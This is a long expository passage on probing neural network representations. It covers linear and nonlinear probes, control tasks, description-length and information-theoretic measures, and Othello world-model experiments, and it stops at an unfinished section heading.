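Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) followed nearly all of these steps in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, an early study of whether a translation network learns English grammar when it trains only on English sentences and their French translations. An encoder read the English sentence, updating its activations after each word, and a decoder produced the French sentence from the encoder's final activations. The network had no attention, so these activations had to summarize the whole sentence.

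Shi and colleagues tested for voice, the distinction between active sentences such as "The lawyer wrote the letter" and passive ones such as "The letter was written by the lawyer". They labelled 10,000 English sentences by applying rules to their parse trees. They then ran the sentences through the encoder and recorded a vector of 1,000 activations for each. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to 9,000 of the vectors and tested it on the other 1,000.

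The probe was right on 92.8% of the 1,000 test sentences, which is 72 errors. Always answering "active" would have given 172 errors, since 82.8% of the sentences were active. Random variation with this many sentences is about one percentage point, so luck does not explain the 10-point difference.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained a network of the same design to output the English sentence it had just read. The probe on this network's vectors classified 82.7% of the sentences correctly, one sentence fewer than it would have got right by always answering "active".

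The copier was nevertheless good at copying. Its BLEU score was 89.11 out of 100. BLEU measures how closely a text matches a reference text:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, and $B$ is a factor that lowers the score if the output is too short. An exact copy of the reference scores 100. The English-French translator scored 24.59. The two figures are not comparable, because a sentence has many good translations and a translator loses points for choosing a different one from the reference.

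The pattern was the same for tense. Probes on the English-French translator and on an English-German one were about 95% accurate, while probes on the copier did hardly better than the majority baseline. Shi and colleagues also repeatedly removed the activations with the smallest weights and refitted the probe, until only ten of the 1,000 activations were left. Accuracy on voice and tense fell only slightly.

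They then tried to extract each sentence's whole parse tree, which shows how its words group into phrases. A linear probe cannot output a tree, so they froze each encoder and trained a new decoder on about 8 million parsed sentences. They scored the trees with F1, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases the decoder found. As benchmarks, they used a network trained to parse and a second copier trained on sentences with scrambled word order.

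| Encoder's training task | F1 of the extracted trees | F1 on 569 shared sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| English to German | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| English to French | 79.3 | 86.6 |
| Copying | 59.4 | 70.9 |
| Copying scrambled sentences | 46.6 | 58.7 |

The first column covers only trees that the scoring software accepted. For every encoder except the parser, it accepted trees for fewer than half of the 2,416 test sentences. The second column is a fairer comparison because it uses sentences for which all five encoders gave an acceptable tree, although these sentences are short. The translators do much better than the copier in both columns.

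### Readable by whom?

The linear probe found no sign of voice in the copier's vector. This is puzzling because the copier's decoder can rebuild most of the text from the same vector, and anyone who has the sentence can see whether it is passive.

Shi and colleagues mention that one could extract grammar from the copier by running its decoder to get the sentence back and then applying an ordinary parser. This procedure also reads the vector, and it would find the voice of most sentences. So the copier keeps voice for that procedure but not for a logistic regression trained on 9,000 sentences. The definition of a retained distinction therefore has to name a kind of probe. A distinction is lost to every method only if the network gives both kinds of input the same vectors, and a low probe score cannot establish that.

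A vector can hold a distinction that no linear probe can read. For example, suppose passive sentences produce the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and active sentences produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No straight line puts more than three of the four points on the correct side. But multiplying the two activations gives 1 for every passive sentence and −1 for every active one.

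Something similar can happen in a trained network. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small language-model-style network to do division modulo 97. Its last stage, which turned the activations into an answer, was nonlinear. The network got about 95% of new problems right, but a linear probe on the activations that fed this last stage got only about 20%, so the network was relying on information that the probe could not extract. In other training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

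Conneau and colleagues later repeated the comparison of copiers and translators, with stricter data and 100,000 training sentences. Their results for tense differ from those of Shi and colleagues:

| Source of the sentence vector | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| Untrained network | 83.7% | 84.9% |
| English-French translator | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Average of the word vectors | 87.8% | 89.1% |

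The majority baseline was 50%, so a linear probe could read tense from this copier's vector. This contradicts the stronger claim that a linear probe can get nothing from a copier's vector, although the translator again did better than the copier. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 77.7%, just below the copier, and averaging the word vectors beat the translator. Switching to a nonlinear probe improved the copier's score twice as much as the translator's, which fits the idea that the copier holds some of the tense information in a less linear form.

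Conneau and colleagues found another such puzzle when they trained a probe to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. The probe was right for 23.3% of sentences with the copier's vectors and 43.8% with the untrained network's, even though the copier has to output that word. The researchers suggest that the copier stores the words in a complex form. It may also have copied these sentences less well, since it was trained on parliamentary proceedings and the test sentences came from books.

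### What the main choices change

**Layer.** Alain and Bengio fitted probes throughout ResNet-50 to predict which of 1,000 classes an image belonged to. The probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time, and the error fell almost steadily to 31% at the last block of layers. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself, so the error fell because the information became easier to read. In a language model, a single position can also gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other words. The best layer also depends on the property. Shi and colleagues could read a word's part of speech better from the lower layer of their translation networks, and the tense of the sentence better from the upper one. If a researcher tries many layers and reports only the best, some of its lead may be luck, so the researcher should use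 a separate set of inputs to choose the layer.

A probe's result depends on which token's vector it reads. A language model that reads from left to right cannot represent the truth of "The city of Paris is in France" at the word "Paris", because the country has not appeared yet. Marks and Tegmark mostly probed the full stop at the end of a statement. When they probed the last word instead, the largest differences between vectors sometimes came from the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed a group whether or not they were true. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of news headlines better when they added a full stop and probed there. The text before the probed word matters too, since their predictions got noticeably worse when they put ten random tokens in front of a name.

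**Kind of probe.** A nonlinear probe can find distinctions that a linear one misses, but it can also do more of the computation itself. The decoder and parser that could read voice from the copier are an extreme case, since the parser does all the grammatical analysis. Gurnee and Tegmark compared their linear probes with small neural networks of 256 units. For places around the world, $R^2$ rose only from 0.911 to 0.926 with the networks, which they take as strong evidence that the information is linear. For places in New York City, it fell from 0.359 to 0.312, so a more flexible probe does not always do better on new data. Saurez and colleagues argue that linear probes suit ordinary language models because important parts of these models, including the final layer, also take weighted sums of the activations.

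**Amount of data.** With too few examples, a probe fits accidents of its training data. Saurez and colleagues had only 39 to 60 examples per class in one comparison, so they left out ordinary trained probes. With more examples, a probe can pick up a fainter or more complicated pattern. This may partly explain why Conneau and colleagues could read tense from a copier and Shi and colleagues could not, but the two studies also used different sentences and word vectors. Belinkov notes that researchers have rarely studied how the size and make-up of the probing data affect the result.

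## When a probe's score shows that the network keeps the distinction

A probe is a trained model, so its score depends both on the network's activations and on what the probe learned from its own labelled examples. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any property that someone could work out from the input. Hewitt (2019), in the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to training a network to recognize objects in a camera's pictures. The network's success doesn't mean that the camera has learned to recognize objects.

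Hewitt also describes a case where the activations hold part of the distinction and the probe supplies the rest. Suppose a language has three parts of speech, but a network's vectors separate words into only two classes, one of which mixes two parts of speech. If each vector also identifies its word, the probe can use its training labels to memorize the part of speech of each word in the mixed class. It will then score well on all three parts of speech, although the network never separated the two in the mixed class.

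### Untrained networks and raw inputs

One safeguard is to train the same probe on something other than the trained network's activations. In a raw-input baseline, the probe gets one fixed vector per word, which contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports this comparison for ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers on top of such word vectors. The probe, which had to choose among 45 part-of-speech tags, was right for 93.7% of test words with the word vectors alone and 97.5% with ELMo's first layer. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can get most of its score without any context.

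An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat, because even random layers mix information from neighbouring words into each vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran ELMo's trained word vectors through layers with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% at part-of-speech tagging on the resulting vectors, compared with 97.3% on ELMo's trained first layer and 97.0% on its second. From these scores, one might conclude that training taught the second layer nothing about parts of speech.

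### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tested this conclusion by measuring how well a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. A word keeps its random tag wherever it appears, so "run" might always count as an adverb. No network could have learned these tags in training, but a probe can memorize them if the vectors show which word is which. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task. They define

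$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Source of the vectors | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | One hidden layer | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
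| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | One hidden layer | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

On ELMo's first layer, adding a hidden layer to the probe improved its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones, so the small gain on the real tags may come from memorizing. The probe with the hidden layer also often mislabelled names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of being plural and being a name, which the linear probe was less able to do.

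The table also suggests that training produced useful information in ELMo's second layer. Probes have more trouble identifying words from this layer than from the untrained layers, yet they predict the real tags about as well, so they must be relying on something other than word identity. Word identity could explain why the first layer scores slightly higher than the second. Hewitt stresses that the results reopen this question but do not settle it.

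A researcher can make a flexible probe more selective by making it smaller. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6, while accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help. Linear probes were the most selective for parts of speech, but they are not best for every property. A harder task is to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. After tuning for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers got 92.8% of these right, and the closest equivalent of a linear probe got 91.0%.

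Selectivity doesn't measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network. A linear probe that scores 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones may not have needed to memorize anything to get the first score. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell why the probe succeeded, but it doesn't show that the distinction is missing.

The control task also assumes that success on arbitrary labels is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. It tested a method that probes a language model through prompts and scored 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points less than on real tags. By this measure, the method was the least selective in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The assumption is also doubtful because, in the table above, the same linear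 probe scores from 65.2% to 75.7% on arbitrary tags, depending on how easily it can identify words from the vectors.

Researchers also have to design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will help solve a task when researchers copy it into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. One control gives all vectors from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but removes any other pattern, so a probe that only detected position would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The study scores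 each probe by the probability that it ranks a random successful vector above a random unsuccessful one. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had detected more than position.

### How hard the probe has to work

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov measure this effort with an idea from data compression. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the network's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label $z_i$ the probability $p(z_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the vector, she needs about

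$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(z_i \mid h_i)$$

bits. A label that the probe predicts with certainty costs nothing, and one with a probability of one half costs one bit.

Bob does not start with a trained probe, however, so the total has to include the cost of getting one. In the version called the online code, Alice sends a small first batch of labels without any predictions. Both of them train the same probe on this batch and use its predictions to send the next batch more cheaply. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

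$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}} \log_2 p_j(z_i \mid h_i)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_j$ is the number of labels sent after batch $j$, $S$ is the number of batches and $p_j$ is the probe trained on the first $t_j$ labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. With one network's vectors, the probe gives each answer a probability of 0.5 until it has been trained on 100 labels, and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.95. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits and the other 900 take about 67, for a total of about 167 bits. With another network's vectors, the probe reaches the same level only after 800 labels, and the total is about 815 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the second network's vectors have a much less obvious relation to the labels.

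On ELMo's word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the control tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The online code still separated the two tasks, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the control tags. A different method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 163 and 267 kilobits. This method also removes units that the probe doesn't need, leaving between 33 and 75 of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer for the real tags and between 137 and 481 for the control tags. In eight of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried on the word vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task, but the description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

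Description length also showed a clearer difference between trained and untrained networks than accuracy did. A probe predicting the type of grammatical link between two words was right 94.0% of the time on ELMo's first layer and 90.3% with random layers. The online code lengths were 74 and 106 kilobits, respectively.

### When the test repeats the training data

The gap between trained and untrained networks may be small partly because of the test data. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 widely used probing datasets and counted the test items that also appear in the probe's training data, always with the same label. A lookup table could label all of these items correctly without any network. These items made up 97.11% of the test items in the part-of-speech data that Hewitt and Liang used, but only 3.35% in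 a dataset about relations between nouns.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items, leaving only words that were new or had appeared with more than one tag. They compared BERT with a copy with all its weights random. On the full test set, a probe with one hidden layer did about 14 points better on the trained network. On the remaining words, this probe scored 84.3% on the trained network and 48.8% on the random one. A linear probe scored 83.3% and 24.8%. The random network mostly helped the probe recognize familiar words, whereas the trained one also helped with words that need context.

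The untrained baseline in Hewitt and Liang's experiment was probably so strong partly because it kept ELMo's trained word vectors. Researchers who report such a baseline should therefore specify which weights were random.

Removing repeated items did not always reveal a difference between BERT and the random copy. On a dataset about what pronouns refer to, a linear probe scored 48.4% on BERT and 49.7% on the random copy.

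Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that simple probes may be enough when the test data are clean, and they question whether description length is inherently better. For a simple linear probe with $p$ weights and $n$ examples, the length of the probe's description is approximately $\frac{p}{2}\log n$. This doesn't depend on which network produced the vectors, so it can't be shorter for the trained one. But Voita and Titov used probes with hidden layers and found that their descriptions were much longer for control tasks than for real ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their doubts to certain datasets, particularly large ones.

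### The case for the strongest probe

Control tasks treat whatever the probe learns for itself as contamination. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this view. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who knows the representation. If half of all sentences are in the past tense, $H(T)$ is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits on new sentences shows that the vectors hold at least 0.7 bits about tense. A better probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that they hold at least 0.9 bits. Apart from random error in measuring its loss, a probe can only underestimate the information, so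 Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, however complex. Under this definition, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and finding the information in the vectors.

By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, computing something from data can't add information about $T$. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, the vectors can't hold less either. The mutual information is then the same before and after BERT, so measuring it reveals nothing about what BERT has learned. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this consequence of their position, and say that researchers need a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

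They also estimated how much BERT's vectors add to vectors that identify only the word. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave an improvement in just five of eleven languages. For grammatical links between words, they gave one in all eleven, but it was never more than 12%. These figures describe how much context matters for each property. Because each figure is the difference between two estimates, it can come out negative even though the true value can't be.

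### Do language models lose anything?

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share a vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar claim for the type of model behind most chatbots. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Under the theorem's conditions, any two different texts that fit in the model's context produce different final vectors at their last token. This holds with probability one over the random starting weights, after any finite number of training steps.

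The proof treats the distance between two texts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because every operation in the model is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights have no chance of falling on the thin set. Training does not lead there either, because training steps do not flatten whole regions of the space of weights onto such a set.

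Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same vector. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact text from the vectors at all positions of one layer. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed vector, then does the same for each later token.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that replace negative values with zero, since this turns both −1 and −2 into 0. Rounding the activations can also make two vectors identical. And the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum distance between vectors, so a difference could be too small for a probe or a later layer to detect. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes language models as invertible if their inputs are restricted to text, even though their building blocks are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs. The paper counts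 a model as invertible if someone can find a way to invert it in practice.

A language model that meets the theorem's conditions therefore never completely loses a difference between two texts. If researchers say that it has lost or merged a distinction, they can only mean that some kind of reader can no longer recover it. It is also unsurprising that an unlimited probe could find the tense of a sentence in the model's vectors, because they preserve the whole sentence.

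### Information for a particular reader

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a measure of what a given kind of reader can recover. Their example is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. It has high mutual information with the plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed readers, such as all linear probes, and define

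$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can achieve with the representation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest it can achieve without it. If the family contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With other restrictions it becomes $R^2$.

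In the earlier example of active and passive sentences, no straight line separated the two passive vectors from the two active ones. If all four are equally common, the vectors hold one bit of information about voice, but the best linear probe can only give each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two activations, a linear probe can read voice from its output, and the usable information rises to one bit. Processing can't create information, but it can make information usable, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes the same point about decrypting a message. Much of what a network's layers do is this kind of processing.

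The argument over simple and strong probes is therefore largely about which question to ask. The strongest probe gives the best estimate of how much information any method could recover from the representation. A linear probe measures how much can be recovered using only weighted sums, which matters because later parts of the network also take such sums. A control task helps researchers judge whether a probe could have memorized its answers, and description length measures how much data or how large a probe it takes to find the pattern.

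Usable information also helps with the problem of word identity. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, ask how much a representation adds for a reader who already has a baseline $B$, such as the word vectors:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

Comparing a probe that has only the word vectors with one that also has a deep layer's vectors can reveal information that comparing separate probes would miss. Suppose that a probe with only the word vectors has a loss of 0.4 bits, and so does a probe with only the deep layer's vectors. The deep layer may still add information, because it may have kept clues from the context while making the word itself harder to identify. If a probe with both sets of vectors has a loss of 0.1 bits, the layer adds 0.3 bits. Hewitt and colleagues found that when they took word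 vectors into account in this way, part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. This fits the earlier finding that ELMo's second layer was more selective than its first.

### Choosing a family of probes

Usable information depends on the family of readers, so the choice of family needs a justification. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose one that doesn't depend on the property being probed. They consider two models that give identical output scores on every input, each computing its scores from its last hidden vector with a linear final layer. Under mild conditions, the two models' last hidden vectors must then be related by an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. The coordinates are therefore partly arbitrary, and a property should not seem readable in one model and unreadable in the other just because the coordinates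 differ.

Lee and Kondor therefore require that if a family includes a probe for one set of coordinates, it also includes the equivalent probe for the other, and that the family has a limited number of adjustable weights. They prove that the only families of single-output probes that meet both conditions are polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of activations, which is enough to read voice in the example above. A family of probes that may use only a few activations fails the first condition, because a change of coordinates can spread the same information over all the activations.

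A full degree-2 probe on 8,192 activations has about 33.6 million weights for each output. Lee and Kondor reduce this number by multiplying a few weighted sums of activations instead of all pairs of activations. On a task that required comparing information from different tokens, a probe with one such product improved on linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points across language models of several sizes. The measure was again how often a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. A linear probe alone would have made this property look much less accessible. The theory narrows the choice of probe but does not determine its degree, and the exact argument applies only to the last hidden layer.

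### Predicting activations from properties

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show how much of the representation a property accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the speech model wav2vec2. A probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and with every class weighted equally. The higher score doesn't show that the speaker accounts for more of the representation, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels.

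Shen and colleagues therefore reverse the direction. Their encoding probe takes a list of properties, such as the speaker, the speech sound and the pitch, and predicts the activations from them by ridge regression. They measure the share of variation in the activations that it fails to explain, $E = 1 - R^2$. They then leave out one property at a time:

$$\text{contribution of property } k = E_{\text{without } k} - E_{\text{all}}$$

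In the basic model, leaving out the sounds increased the error more than leaving out the speaker, although the speaker was easier to decode. The decoding and reconstruction results differed most in a version that the researchers had trained further to recognize speakers. In its top layers, a decoding probe could still identify speech sounds better than the baseline, but leaving out the sounds barely affected the reconstruction, while leaving out the speaker left almost all the variation unexplained.

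The method offers another way to separate grammar from word identity. In BERT, leaving out grammatical features increased the error even though the encoding probe still had vectors for the words, so grammar accounts for some variation that the word vectors do not explain. Shen and colleagues caution that the size of a property's contribution depends on how many numbers describe it, and that ridge regression can miss nonlinear relations. A property that accounts for little variation may still affect the model's output.

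### What a failed probe shows

A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the information in a representation, but no upper bound. A representation can therefore contain all the information about a distinction even when a probe fails to find it, as with the sentence-copying network, where a linear probe found nothing about voice in the vectors.

A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the network, such as poor labels, too few examples or the wrong layer or position. A researcher can check for some of these by using the same probe and labels on vectors where the property should be readable. The comparison between copying and translating networks included such a check, since the probe that failed on the copier succeeded on the translator. If accuracy is still rising as the researcher adds examples, the probe may need more data. If a linear probe fails but a degree-2 probe succeeds and beats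 its control task, the vectors probably encode the property in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

When all these attempts fail, the researcher has good evidence that the property is hard to recover with the kinds of probes tried. If the network's next step is a single weighted sum of the same activations, and a well-trained linear probe can't predict the property from them, then that step can't extract it either.

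## Which distinctions training keeps and which it merges

A probe can only find what training has left in the activations. The loss depends only on outputs, so training penalizes a network for merging situations that need different outputs but does not require it to distinguish situations that need the same output.

If two inputs with different correct outputs produce the same vector at some layer, and the later layers receive nothing else, the network gives both the same output. It therefore gets at least one wrong, which raises the loss.

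Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a formal version of this idea for networks that predict the next token of a sequence. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that a sequence $x$ leads to, such as the board after a list of moves. They sort states into groups with a function $q$, called a coarsening, for which

$$q(x) = q(x') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \text{Next}(\phi(x)) = \text{Next}(\phi(x'))$$

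where $\text{Next}(s)$ is the set of legal next tokens in state $s$. For an image classifier, the correct label takes the place of this set. The loss penalizes merging inputs from different groups but not merging inputs from the same group.

### A walk along a line

One of the tests by Vafa and colleagues uses a walk along a line of five positions. Each token is a step left, a pause or a step right, and a step off the end of the line is not legal. The walk picks at random among the legal tokens, so the correct predictions are:

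| Position | Left | Pause | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The five states give only three different predictions, so $q$ puts positions 2, 3 and 4 in one group. A network that treated position 1 like position 2 would give each token a probability of one third at position 1, which would raise its loss there from $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) to $\ln 3$ (about 1.10). Confusing positions 2 and 3 would not increase its loss on the next token.

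Merging positions 2, 3 and 4 might lose information that matters later, because two steps to the right lead from position 3 to the end of the line but from position 2 only to position 4. A recurrent network carries a running summary from token to token, so it has to keep all five positions distinct in that summary. A transformer, the kind of language model that uses attention, has access to every earlier token and can work out the position afresh each time. The output of its last layer affects only the prediction of the next token, so that layer can merge positions 2, 3 and 4 without making that prediction worse.

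This reasoning shows which merges training permits. Experiments have to show which ones actually happen.

### Othello from move lists alone

The board game Othello is a harder test because the state is a whole board. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

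In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, written in a vocabulary of 60 tokens. Nothing in the data described the board, the colours of the discs, the rules or which squares are neighbours. On new games, the network's top move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

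They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong more than 25% of the time on the random network, so the probe alone does not explain the low error.

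Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by editing the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers otherwise restore the original board. They then took the network's top $N$ moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted wrong and missing moves. The average over 1,000 positions was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59).

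Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. They used the same network but labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Write $m = 1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $m = -1$ for one that belongs to the opponent. Write $t = 1$ if it is Black's turn and $t = -1$ if it is White's. The colour of the disc is then

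$$c = m \cdot t$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. A weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can't compute this product, just as no weighted sum could separate the active and passive sentences in the earlier example.

The coarsening helps explain why the network would represent the board this way. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. Predicting them therefore requires knowing which discs belong to the player about to move, but not which are black. The network keeps the colours, since a nonlinear probe can read them, but they are harder to extract.

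The new labels also made the network simpler to edit. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn the board.

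### Learning something new about the board

Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello moves rely on the board when they learn a new task from a few examples. They call their method an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when the data allow several. Although it is called a probe, the method uses only the network's predictions after further training, not its activations.

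The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and train a copy of the network on 100 move lists with these labels. They then record the copy's predictions for other move lists. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time. If $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is the prediction for the move list $x$ after training on data set $D$, the two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

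$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB measures how well the network *respects* state, by giving the same answer to two move lists that lead to the same board. D-IB measures how well it *distinguishes* state, by giving answers that vary independently for different boards. A network that always answers 0 would score perfectly on R-IB and fail D-IB. Because two different boards get the same random label half the time, the researchers rescale the measures. On the new scale, 1 is a perfect result and 0 is the result of an uninformative model.

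In randomly chosen games, two move lists usually lead to the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could do well just by recognizing reorderings. To rule out this shortcut, they used 210 ten-move openings that were all reorderings of one another.

The networks' top moves in Othello were mostly legal. The paper gives the share as about 90% in one passage and 99.2% to 99.9% in the detailed results. The next table compares these networks with others of the same design that learned the new task from random starting weights. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a running summary.

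| Network | R-IB, random start | R-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, random start | D-IB, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on moves made four of the five networks more consistent about the same board and all five worse at telling different boards apart. On the five-position walk, the transformer was also worse than the other four designs at distinguishing states (0.677, compared with 0.803 to 0.921). This fits the idea that a transformer has less need to carry its position forward.

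To see which boards the networks confused, Vafa and colleagues computed D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with different legal moves and pairs with the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.625 on the first group and 0.458 on the second. All five networks showed this gap, both in Othello and on the five-position walk, so they partly follow the coarsening $q$.

A last experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a network further to output the whole board. Even when that board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

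### Do the two findings conflict?

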